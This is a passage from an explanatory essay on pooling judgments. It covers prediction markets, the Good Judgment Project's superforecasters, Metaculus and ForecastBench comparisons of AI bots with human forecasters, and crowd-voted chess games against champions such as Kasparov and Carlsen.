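In the earliest of these projects, published in 2015, the market on 44 psychology studies beat the survey. The advantage looks smaller in *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 103 findings from four projects. Market prices picked the right outcome 73% of the time. Their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, against 0.56 for the average survey answer. The scientists clearly knew something about which results would replicate, but a simple average of their survey answers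 captured nearly all of it.

Markets can still help researchers decide which studies to check. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. They then repeated the twelve with the highest prices and the twelve with the lowest, and 83% of the high-priced studies replicated, compared with 33% of the low-priced ones.

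The gap between markets and averages is also small outside science. *Prediction Without Markets* found that prediction markets for football, baseball and film were only slightly more accurate than polls and simple statistical models.

### Where markets go wrong

Having few traders is an obvious weakness, since one person's mistake can set the price and nobody may be around to correct it. Iowa's 1988 market had 155 active traders and a total turnover of about 8,000 dollars. It was the only one of the five that didn't significantly beat even the raw polls over its whole run. (It also had the fewest polls to compare with, which made significance harder to reach.)

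Long horizons cause problems even in busier markets. More than 90 days before an election, Iowa's prices on who would win stayed near 50 cents even when adjusted polls strongly favoured one side. Berg and colleagues had found that the market did especially well this far ahead, but only against raw polls, which are least accurate then. A bet lasting several years also ties up money. Buying a near-certain contract for 95 cents and waiting four years for a dollar earns about 1.3% a year. Unless the exchange pays interest, a bank account may be a better investment, so the price can stay wrong.

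Prices can also be too high for unlikely events. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 5 cents and the true chance is 2%, a seller risks 95 cents for an expected gain of 3 cents. Many people won't bother, while others enjoy betting on longshots. Erikson and Wlezien cite Bob Dole's 1996 presidential campaign as an overpriced longshot. His defeat alone doesn't prove this, because a candidate with a real 10% chance loses nine times out of ten. Berg and Rietz (2019) point out in *Longshots, overconfidence and efficiency on the Iowa Electronic Market* that a test has to compare prices with how often such events happen across many markets.

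A market also can't gather information that its traders don't have. Ford asked employees to bet on whether focus groups would like proposed car features, such as an in-car vacuum cleaner. Contracts trading below about 70 cents were badly overpriced, and focus groups apparently never liked features that had mixed support among employees. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found the same pattern after the hundredth trade in a contract, so too little trading probably wasn't the cause. More likely, Ford's employees shared a mistaken idea of what customers wanted.

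Traders in public markets can share a bias too. These markets did poorly in the 2022 US midterm elections, and *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022) suggested that bettors might have overcorrected for earlier polling errors or followed too much conservative media. It also considered bad luck, and one election can't settle which explanation is right.

Deliberate manipulation has distorted prices less than one might expect. Berg and colleagues report that known attempts on the Iowa markets had little visible effect at the time and none that lasted. The 500-dollar limit helped, and other traders can profit by correcting a false price. But traders can also tamper with the information that decides a bet. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, mentions people threatening journalists to suppress information that would have made those people lose money. He considers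 this rare, and worries more about traders who exploit contract wording that doesn't match the intended question.

Insider trading is a more ambiguous failure. An insider's bets can make the price more accurate, which is the purpose of a company market, but they also take money from everyone else, and outsiders who expect to lose will eventually leave. Insiders also don't always improve the forecast. At Google, a project's team members and their friends made about 10% of the trades on that project. Their trades leaned optimistic and made no systematic profit.

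### AI traders

According to Alexander, prediction markets went from an obscure hobby to a multi-billion-dollar industry in 2026, with Kalshi and Polymarket among the large exchanges. At the industry's annual conference, he found that people mainly wanted to talk about AI forecasters. One founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another developer reported beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

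Alexander believes them. Still, these claims come from developers describing their own products, and people whose bots lost money have less reason to mention it. Turning 35 dollars into 2 million takes almost 16 doublings, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation unless very many people tried. But a large profit doesn't require forecasts much better than a good human's. Alexander points out that a skilled person may spend hours finding and studying a mispriced contract, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this for hundreds of markets a week. The founder said he couldn't do it again, because his AI had already taken the easy money and similar AIs were now competing for what was left.

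None of this shows how much of the trading is automated. A few programs that buy and sell all day can account for most of the volume while people hold most of the contracts. The programs' share of trades, share of money and influence on the price can all be very different. Whether the forecast is mainly theirs or people's depends on their influence on the price.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz's formula gives a rough estimate of that influence. If 1,000 people with 100 dollars each believe on average that an event is 40% likely, and ten AI traders with 90,000 dollars each believe it is 60% likely, the price settles at 58 cents. The people outnumber the AIs a hundred to one but lower the price by only 2 cents, so the forecast is essentially that of the ten AIs. If several of the AIs run on the same underlying model, there may be only two or three independent opinions among them.

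Alexander expects markets to stay useful even so. Different AIs may disagree, or their makers may bias them, and a market gives people a common price they can use without trusting any one company. Cheap AI forecasts could also ease the shortage of traders, since a question would no longer need to attract enough money to be worth an expert's time. These are good reasons to keep the market, but they would still apply if all the traders were AIs.

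People would still improve a market's forecasts when they know something the AIs can't look up. In a presidential election, they may know very little of that kind, because the polls are public. In a market like Hewlett-Packard's, a salesperson who has just heard that a client is about to cancel can sell before the news reaches any AI. That one trade may improve the forecast more than many bets by people who have read the same news as the AIs.

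## Pooling selected forecasters, and the AI systems that have caught up

In a prediction market, traders decide how much their own opinions count. An organiser can instead ask everyone for a probability, track their accuracy, and give the better forecasters more weight. The best-known trial was a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Research teams competed to forecast world events, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, did so well that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years.

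Tetlock had spent years collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics, and the experts did barely better than chance, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). This gave him reason to distrust credentials, so the project recruited thousands of volunteers and used their results to identify the good forecasters.

### The Good Judgment Project's method

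The project gave some randomly chosen volunteers less than an hour of training in probability. It put some volunteers into online teams, where they shared information and criticised each other's reasoning. After each year it moved the most accurate 2% into elite teams and called them superforecasters. A formula combined everyone's probabilities, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, and pushed the result towards 0 or 1.

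The figure for the effect of training comes from *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang and colleagues, 2016). The other figures in this table come from Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015).

| Step | Comparison | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Trained against untrained volunteers | 6–11% |
| Teams | Ordinary teams against people working alone, first year | 23% |
| Selection and elite teams | Superforecasters against their own earlier results | 50% |
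| Everything together | The project's forecasts against IARPA's control group | 60% in the first year, 78% in the second |

These percentages can't be added together, because each has a different baseline. The 50% is also the hardest to attribute to a single cause, because the new superforecasters got better teammates, a flattering title and another year of practice all at once, and they weren't randomly assigned to the elite teams. Selection did find real skill, though. About 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% the following year, when luck alone would have kept about 2% there.

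The last step, which forecasters call extremizing, looks like cheating at first. If the average forecast is 70%, why should anyone report 84%? Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that moves them to 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or 84%. Averaging the two forecasts gives only 70%, because each person is rightly cautious about what they don't know. A common formula for the correction is:

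$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p^{a}}{p^{a}+(1-p)^{a}}$$

With $a = 2$, 70% becomes 84%. If both people had found the same evidence, the right value would be $a = 1$, which leaves the average unchanged. Teammates have already shared much of what they know, so their average needs a smaller correction than the average of strangers. Baron and colleagues (2014) give a second reason for the correction in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Random error can lower an honest forecast of 97% by many points but raise it by only 3, so it pulls the average towards the middle.

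Extremizing can also make a forecast worse. Moving a forecast from 70% to 84% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 77% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts. The project could use hundreds of resolved questions to set $a$, but someone with a single important question and no history would have to guess it.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared these polls with markets. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to submit probabilities, alone or in teams, on 261 events over two years. The market beat a simple average of the polls in both years. But when the researchers weighted the team forecasts by recency and track record and then recalibrated them, the team polls beat the market. Their advantage was largest early in long-running questions, when Iowa's election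 markets were also weak. The traders used play money, so the study doesn't show that polls would beat a market with large sums at stake.

The project used an open competition to find a few dozen very good forecasters whom no employer would have picked from their CVs, and then put them in teams. These teams of superforecasters were closer to Mannes, Soll and Larrick's select crowds than to the ordinary crowd that guessed the weight of Galton's ox.

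### Did they beat intelligence analysts?

David Ignatius reported in the *Washington Post* in 2013 that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified reports. This is the project's most famous result, and it would be strong evidence that amateurs can outperform professionals if the comparison were fair.

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) found the evidence much weaker than the slogan suggests. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market inside the intelligence community, while the project's came from its best statistical pooling method, so the two sides differed in how they combined opinions as well as in who took part. Atanasov's experiment found that a well-tuned team poll can beat a market even when forecasters are randomly assigned to one or the other, so the pooling method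 alone could explain some, perhaps most, of the gap.

Secret information may also have been of little use on these questions. An intercepted phone call might reveal a planned coup, but it probably wouldn't help much in forecasting next month's currency rates. The comparison is still good evidence that a pool of outsiders with public information could compete with the analysts' own market. It doesn't show that a typical superforecaster knows more than a typical analyst, and it is even weaker evidence that one knows more than the best analyst on a given country.

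### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, publishes a pooled forecast for most of its questions, using a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. According to Metaculus, this pooled forecast has ranked among the site's ten best forecasters over every two-year period since 2016. That record is much better evidence for pooling than one accurate crowd estimate at a livestock show, which could have been luck.

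Since 2024 the site has also tested people against bots, AI systems that research each question and submit a forecast without human help. The human team is ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the site. The bot team is the ten bots that score best on a separate set of questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions used to compare the teams. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

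The bot team's score on a question compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{head-to-head score} = 100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}$$

Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table gives an example for each average, showing what forecast would have earned the bots that score if the professionals had given 70% to an event that happened.

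| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Equivalent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 | 69.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result. Its p-value implies an interval of roughly plus or minus 6 points, wider than in spring. So although the gap shrank, this isn't stronger evidence than the spring result that the teams are equal. Either team could still have a modest real advantage.

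Bots probably didn't get worse up to mid-2025, although the early scores make it look that way. Multiple-choice and numerical questions first appeared in 2025, and bots did poorly on them. The professionals were also improving. They told Metaculus that learning to work together and borrowing each other's forecasting habits had helped them more than AI tools had. A simple bot running GPT-4o fell from 4th place in the first tournament to 82nd of 96 in the fourth, which suggests that its competitors were getting better. Bots had no match against the professionals in the second half of 2025, so the scores can't show whether the bots caught up gradually or suddenly.

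In spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the average was nearly level, only because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. According to Metaculus, the bots were ahead on numerical questions (3.47) and behind on yes/no questions (−2.51), though these subsets are small.

Humans did better in the individual rankings for a while. In Q2 2025 every professional beat every bot. In spring 2026 professionals took nine of the top ten places, and in summer they took six, including the top four. With this many entrants and about a hundred questions, the exact order depends a lot on luck, but the bots are clearly gaining on the professionals.

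### A human crowd against an AI crowd

Both sides in these comparisons are pools, though people often describe the results as "humans against AI". The professionals could read each other's forecasts and argue in the comments, and they had three days per question in spring. So they had much of the Good Judgment method of selection, teamwork and pooling. Each bot had an hour and a half and did not discuss questions with other bots, but many of the bots are small pools themselves. The winner in Q2 2025 combined five separate forecasts from three different models.

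The professionals on the human team could use AI tools for research, so the tournament compared ten skilled people with access to AI against ten AI systems that had no human help on individual questions.

For someone deciding whether to assemble a crowd at all, the best bot's score on its own is more informative. In spring it scored −4.51 against the whole team of ten professionals, about as much as it would lose by forecasting 67% when they forecast 70%. That is a real loss if it reflects a lasting difference, but a small one for replacing ten experts and three days of work with one program.

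Adding more bots helped only up to a point. In spring, teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In summer, pooling all 274 bots gave −12.08, far below the top ten's −0.26, because the weak bots pulled the median away from the good ones. Good bots may also add little to each other. Nine of the ten best independent bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey used GPT-5.4 in their final forecasts. Metaculus suggests choosing bots that complement each other instead of just adding the next-highest-ranked one.

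The tournament could score all twenty professionals and bots together, which would show whether people still add something to the bots even if they no longer beat them. That would be more useful than knowing which team wins. Averaging two equally accurate teams cuts the expected squared error by 10% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and by 25% if the correlation is 0.5. The professionals and the bots did well on different questions in spring, so their errors probably aren't identical.

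### ForecastBench and the missing rematch

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, the leaderboard that adjusts Brier scores for difficulty. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values mean the data can't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it.

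By October the best AI systems scored 68.8 on ForecastBench's index, superforecasters scored 68.9 and ordinary people averaged 62.8, according to Harford. The best AI systems were therefore level with superforecasters and far ahead of the ordinary person. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and someone who always says 50% would score 50. Harford's examples fit an index of $100(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}})$, on which 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097 and 62.8 to about 0.138.

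The benchmark has two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and "market" questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, Cassi's system ranked above superforecasters on market questions, which more often need judgement about one-off events.

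The superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, which is a big problem because AI systems now answer different questions. The institute adjusts for the difference statistically, but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, and in mid-October Harford wrote that more human forecasts were coming.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the human baseline as well as the date. Good Judgment is the company that grew out of the project, and it has an obvious interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but some of its points are good. The 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas discussion and updating were central to the original method. ForecastBench therefore compares AI systems with the median of isolated superforecasters, which is a weaker baseline than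 a superforecaster team.

The company also raises the problem that an AI that repeats the market price is passing on a crowd's opinion, so its good score is partly the crowd's. An earlier analysis by the institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. The same worry applies to any newer system that looks up prices. Copying can't explain the whole result, because dataset questions, where the AI systems caught up first, usually have no price to copy.

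Good Judgment's examples of superforecasters' superiority are less convincing. Before the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while market odds were in the low 90s and an AI system's forecast dipped below 90%. The cut happened, but a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of 0.0064, almost as good as the perfect score of 0 for a forecast of 100%, and one such case can't show whether the certainty was justified. The company also cited Metaculus's professionals as leading AI "by a large margin", but the spring and summer 2026 results have made that claim out of date.

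Metaculus's test is the fairer of the two, because the humans and AI systems answered the same questions at about the same time and the humans could work as a team. It still produced a near tie. Good Judgment's criticisms weaken ForecastBench's evidence that AI systems have caught up, but they don't explain Metaculus's result.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and bots forecast about fifty questions each season. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI from the company Preseen came third. An AI won the summer Cup, which no AI had done before, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

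Winning a contest with many entrants takes some luck as well as skill, and bold forecasters are more likely than cautious ones to finish either first or near the bottom. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, calls Cup results more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. He works with Preseen, so he is playing down results that could promote his own side. Still, AI held five of the top ten places in late August, which is harder to attribute to one lucky entry.

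De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. An AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week, and for one Cup question Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. One of the usual reasons for asking a crowd is that, with enough people, someone will probably read Amharic or follow Vatican newsletters, but an AI can now check all these sources itself.

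### What the questions leave out

The questions in these tournaments are mostly short-term and well documented. In Metaculus's spring tournament, for example, forecasters predicted how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and every question was settled between January and May. This makes scoring quick and fair, but it favours anyone who can find the right data series fast. Good Judgment says its clients ask it about new risks with little data, and that it hasn't found AI to be as good as superforecasters on those questions, though it admits its sample is small.

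Decision-makers also tend to want conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters, but didn't want to guess how it compared with an average smart person.

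Causal questions are harder still. Central banks often cut interest rates when they expect unemployment to rise, so the answer to "If the bank cuts rates, will unemployment rise?" may be yes even if the cut itself reduces unemployment. One way to isolate the cut's effect is to forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in the rate cut. Ten yes/no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, more than any human team would want to work through, but an AI could do it. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but of no studies showing how well it works. The institute plans to test causal forecasting in the strategy game Freeciv because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

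Human and AI forecasters have both struggled to predict progress in AI. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved mathematics problems, that year, and AI did solve one. A single miss at 5% is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but Alexander describes forecasters underestimating AI progress every year.

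## Choosing moves by vote: chess champions against the world

An organiser can average a crowd's forecasts, but a crowd playing chess has to choose a single move, even when half of it wants to attack and half wants to defend. It can't take the move back, so a crowd that votes well fifty times can still lose by voting badly once. Chess is still useful for studying crowds because computers can now identify which votes were mistakes.

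### How the 1999 game worked

Microsoft posted each of Kasparov's moves at 3 pm New York time, along with recommendations from four advisers: Etienne Bacrot (16), Florin Felecan (19), Irina Krush (15) and Elisabeth Pähtz (14). Anyone could then vote until 9 am the next day, as Krush and Regan (1999) explain in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. Each side therefore moved once every two days. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move.

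Many of the voters weren't good at chess. Michael Nielsen, who studied the game for a book about the future of science, notes that on one move, illegal moves got 2.4% of the vote. Moves that experts considered obviously bad sometimes got up to 10% of the vote.

Votes like these did little harm because they were scattered. Suppose half of 5,000 voters choose at random among 30 possible moves, so that each move gets about 83 of their votes. If the other 2,500 split 60–40 between two moves that advisers have recommended, those moves get 1,500 and 1,000 votes from them, and the random votes don't change the result. A plurality vote is therefore very good at removing random mistakes, but it doesn't correct a mistake that thousands of people make for the same reason, and it can't produce a good move that nobody has thought of.

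### Krush's analysis tree

Microsoft also ran a public forum where the World's players could discuss the game. According to Nielsen, most of the experts ignored it. Krush, who was the reigning US women's champion but had a lower rating than two of the other advisers, read it closely. She also wrote to strong players outside the forum, including grandmasters at a chess school in St Petersburg, and collected the best ideas in a public analysis tree.

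An analysis tree lists the possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on. Suppose the World is considering moves A and B. Move A wins against two of Kasparov's three possible replies but loses to the third. Since Kasparov will choose the third, A is a losing move. Move B leads to an even game against every reply, so B is better. If someone later finds a winning answer to Kasparov's third reply to A, A becomes the better move.

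One person's discovery deep in the tree can therefore outweigh thousands of opinions about A, and anyone with a chessboard can check it. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, by contrast, one accurate guess among 787 hardly moves the average. The tree also saved people from spending time on ideas that someone else had already refuted.

Krush gained her influence on move 10, with a queen move that attacked two of Kasparov's pawns. Nobody was known to have played it in that position before. She had found it on an old pocket chess set, studied it for more than a week and told Pähtz about it before the vote. The move won the vote narrowly, and Kasparov called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess". From then until move 50, the World always played what Krush recommended, even when the other three advisers disagreed with her. According to Bean's *Chess Dispute*, published just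 before the game ended, the World followed her on 53 of the first 57 moves.

Other players contributed to Krush's recommendations. On move 16, the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman emailed to point out an error in her analysis, and she switched to a better move. On move 35, Kasparov moved his king into a corner, which made almost all of the World's preparation useless. The exception was one paragraph in an email that Ken Regan, a computer scientist and strong player, had sent to one of Krush's trainers the day before. Krush's *Kasparov Versus the World* describes how this paragraph showed that a natural-looking pawn advance would lose by force. She and her helpers worked through the night from Regan's analysis, and two moves later the World had a defence that Kasparov had overlooked.

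The voters almost rejected this defence. At move 36 the World had only one good move, and it won the vote by less than one percentage point. Krush later wrote that the World had to find the best move and then build enough support for it.

Far fewer people analysed the game than voted. Marko and Haworth estimate that 90–95% of voters saw only the advisers' moves, which leaves perhaps 250 to 500 people who looked any further, and the 10 to 20 regular analysts did most of the analysis. Marko was the volunteer who picked out the forum's best posts, so he was well placed to know, but he was not neutral. After weeks of personal insults, Krush briefly left the forum, and she came back when other players organised a petition. By move 40 she was reading only about 20 posters, and by move 50, with school and tournaments taking up her time, fewer than a dozen.

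### How the World lost

After 50 moves, each side had a queen. Kasparov also had a pawn three steps from the far edge of the board, where it would become a second queen and win the game. The World had two pawns, both further back. The World could still draw by attacking Kasparov's king repeatedly so that he never had time to advance the pawn, or by pushing its own pawns fast enough to distract him.

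Shortly after the game Peter Karrer, a Swiss member of the World team, computed tablebases for parts of this ending. A tablebase works backwards from finished games to find the result of every possible position with a few pieces, assuming perfect play. Larger tablebases later covered the whole ending, so the World's last votes can be graded:

| Move | What the World played | What Krush recommended | Result with perfect play afterwards |
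|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Pawn forward two squares (b5) | King into the corner (Ka1) | Draw |
| 52 | King in front of its own pawn (Kb2) | King to the side of the pawn's path (Kc1) | Draw |
| 54 | Pawn sacrifice (b4) | The same | Loss |
| 58 | Queen to e4 | Queen to f5 | Already lost |

On move 51, the voters went against Krush for the first time in more than 40 moves. The pawn advance won by about 39% to 34%, so most people had voted for something else. The three advisers who made recommendations each suggested a different move. Microsoft had asked them not to coordinate, and Marko and Haworth list "overly-independent" recommendations among the event's problems. Independence helps when judgments are averaged, but in a plurality vote it can split the support for sensible moves, so that a move most people didn't want wins. A runoff would at least have let the other voters choose between the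 top two moves.

Then someone calling himself Jose Unodos claimed that he had rigged the vote by voting repeatedly under different email addresses. Microsoft replied that this was impossible. Two moves later Martin Sims, another forum member, voted about 250 times for a move that gave away the World's queen for nothing, and it received nearly 5% of the vote. This share was larger than the margin at move 51, according to *The Kasparov-World Queen Endgame*, by Krush, Regan and Hodges. So one person could have changed the result at move 51, but that doesn't prove that anyone did. An anonymous prankster's claim is weak evidence, and casual players might choose to push a pawn that Kasparov's queen is attacking even without any rigging.

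On move 52, the forum worked out in about 36 hours that the World's king belonged on a square where Kasparov's queen couldn't usefully attack it and where it didn't block its own pawn. Much of this analysis came from Carter Mobley, who posted as "Alekhine via Ouija". But two advisers preferred a weaker move, which put the king in front of the pawn, and a third was unavailable. The moderator, usually neutral, argued against the forum's choice, and the Russian chess school hadn't yet updated its website. Chess programs also rated the weaker move slightly higher, and it won by a small margin. This is the clearest failure of aggregation in the game, because the forum had found the right move but its analysis didn't reach enough voters in time.

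On move 54 the World played the move Krush and the forum recommended, and it lost the game. The move offered Kasparov a pawn to free the World's queen to attack his king. Krush and the forum had worked out that a similar sacrifice would draw with the World's king on the square they had wanted at move 52. But the king was in the corner, where Kasparov's queen could attack it, so the sacrifice failed. Regan later admitted in a comment on Nielsen's essay that he had first suggested it. The other three advisers had recommended queen moves, any of which would have drawn, according to the tablebases.

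By move 58 the World's position was lost against perfect play, although the players didn't know this. Because of an email problem, Kasparov's move didn't reach Krush until after 1 am, when she was in bed, and she had school tests the next morning. She sent her recommendation that afternoon. Microsoft said that it arrived after 4 pm Pacific time, when no one was left to post it. Two of the remaining advisers recommended a queen move that the forum already knew was losing, and it won the vote. On move 59, furious players voted in protest to give away their queen. That move got 66% of the vote, but Microsoft annulled the result, citing ballot-stuffing.

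### Which mistake mattered most

Accounts of the game differ on where the World lost it, partly because some were written before the tablebases existed. Bean blamed the missing email at move 58. Nielsen thought move 51 was arguably decisive, and Kasparov also felt the game swung his way after it. Marko and Haworth called move 52 "probably the crucial weakening", but noted that the theoretical loss came at move 54. Krush and colleagues suspected that move 52 would already have lost if Kasparov had replied correctly. According to Regan's comment, computations finished in 2008 confirmed that move 54 was the losing one.

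The losing move came from the people giving the advice, and the voters' mistake was to trust them over three advisers who happened to be right. This was reasonable after 40 moves of following Krush successfully. It also makes a popular version of the story look wrong. Crowther (2025), in *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*, writes that the voting system's weakness showed when the voters ignored the best advice at a key moment. They did ignore it at moves 51 and 52, but that only left the World with a harder position to defend.

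The delayed email may still have deprived the World of a practical chance, because a person, even Kasparov, doesn't always win a position that perfect play would win. After the game he published an analysis to prove that he would have beaten the better queen move too. Regan found a flaw in it over a long weekend, without a computer. Karrer's tablebases then showed that Kasparov was right about the result, but that the win required a different method from his.

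### A crowd, or a few experts with followers?

Nielsen argues that the World played better than any of its members could have, and perhaps better than anyone in history except Kasparov at his peak. Kasparov thought he was really playing against Smart Chess, Krush's management company. If he was right, the game is weaker evidence of what crowds can do, including whether people could pool their efforts against a more capable AI.

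Several people who commented on Nielsen's essay took Kasparov's side. One of them, a strong tournament player named Steven, argued that the voters' average skill was irrelevant, because a team of one champion and twenty beginners plays like a champion if the beginners do what the champion says. A former voter named Brian wrote that by move 18 he rarely looked at anyone's recommendations except Krush's, since her move was obviously going to win the vote. The voting figures support both of them, because 5,000 people who choose one adviser's move 41 times in a row are adding very little chess knowledge of their own.

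Krush had a lot of help, though. Marko and Haworth name about 50 contributors, several of them grandmasters, and important ideas came from people Microsoft would never have thought to hire. According to Regan, two amateurs found tricks that could have changed the course of the game if the World had chosen the better queen move on move 58. The open forum was a good way to find a few dozen useful analysts, and Krush combined their work well. The vote itself mostly added risk. If Krush had made the final decisions with the same analysts advising her, the team would have avoided the mistakes at moves 51, 52 and 58, but not the one at move 54.

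It's also unclear how much stronger than its members the World really was, because the slow pace helped it a lot. Chess ratings predict a player's expected score (counting a draw as half a win) from the rating difference $d$:

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

Steven put Kasparov 300 to 400 rating points above Krush, which would give her an expected score of only 9–15% against him at a normal pace. But Kasparov's advantage came partly from calculating quickly in his head and knowing openings by heart, and people with two days per move can move pieces on a real board and look up openings. Steven himself struggled in games at one move a day against people rated 1,000 points below him, whom he could beat blindfolded at normal speed. He guessed that three ordinary grandmasters working together at this pace would be favourites against Kasparov. Nobody tested this in 1999, though it would have shown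 whether the thousands of other participants were needed.

Both sides also used computers. Kasparov had human assistants and programs such as Deep Junior, and the World had a "Computer Chess Team" of volunteers. Neither side could rely on its programs in the queen ending. In one later test by Karrer, the program Crafty ran for more than 22 minutes without finding a move that would have drawn the game.

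Kasparov could read the World's forum, where players had to explain their plans in public to win votes for them. He used this advantage extensively, which makes the World's performance more impressive than the result suggests. A private forum would have kept those plans from him, but it would also have made it harder for a stranger like Mobley to help.

### Bigger crowds, mixed results

The former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an internet team in 1996, under a system that did much less to help the team's members work together. But advisers and a forum don't reliably solve that problem. Chess.com has since run several games with both, and the results vary widely.

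| The World's opponent | Players on the World's side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan Anand, 2024 | 68,969 | Anand won in 24 moves |
| Magnus Carlsen, 2025 | 143,000 | Draw in 32 moves |
| Levy Rozman, 2025 | 225,054 | Rozman won in 41 moves |
| Judit Polgar | 77,000 | Polgar won in 27 moves |

According to Green in *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game*, Anand had learnt from Kasparov's experience. The grandmaster Luke McShane thinks Anand was clever to choose a murky opening in which the World could easily go wrong. On move 14, the World took a pawn with its queen. The capture also protected another pawn and threatened a third, so it's easy to see why people liked it. But it let Anand's queen join a crushing attack on the World's king.

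Carlsen's game nearly went the same way. On move 5, the early voting favored a bishop move that pinned one of his knights against his queen. It looked aggressive but lost a piece for nothing, which would almost certainly have lost the game against Carlsen. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that it finished with 35% of the vote, only 700 votes behind the move the World played. If about 350 people had switched, the World would have played the bishop move. *Magnus Vs. The World Update* credits a "massive team discussion effort" with turning the vote around.

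After that the World played solidly. Carlsen thought he was slightly better early on, missed an idea around move 15, and said that the World then "didn't give me a single chance". The game ended in a draw when the World gave check repeatedly until the same position had occurred three times. The rules may have helped the World a little. Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* explains that they played Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Carlsen therefore couldn't steer the World into an opening that only he had studied, although the World couldn't look up the opening in books either.

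Rozman, a popular chess teacher on YouTube and an International Master, one title below grandmaster, is a much weaker player than Carlsen, but he beat a larger crowd. The coaches warned against a pawn advance on move 16, which the World narrowly avoided but then played on the next move. On move 18 the coaches' idea won by just 17 votes and gave the World new chances, but the World fell into a trap on move 21. Dane Mattson, who coached the World in both games, joked in TarjeiJS's *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* that the voters had caught "capturing fever", which the team discussion couldn't cure.

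Adding voters doesn't prevent mistakes like these. If 55% of players would choose a bad move, a crowd of 100 might avoid it by luck, but a crowd of 100,000 almost certainly won't. *Judit Polgar Crushes The World, Checkmates 77,000 Players In 27 Moves* quotes Polgar as saying that anyone from a near-beginner to a strong club player could have made the World's one opening mistake.

More people may even make coordination harder. Carlsen's opponents cast about 16,000 votes per move and Rozman's about 24,000, compared with about 5,000 in 1999. Neither of the larger crowds had an obvious equivalent of Krush, someone whose recommendation most voters would accept over their own first impression. We can't be confident that this explains the results, because the opponents, openings and voters all differed and each match was a single game.

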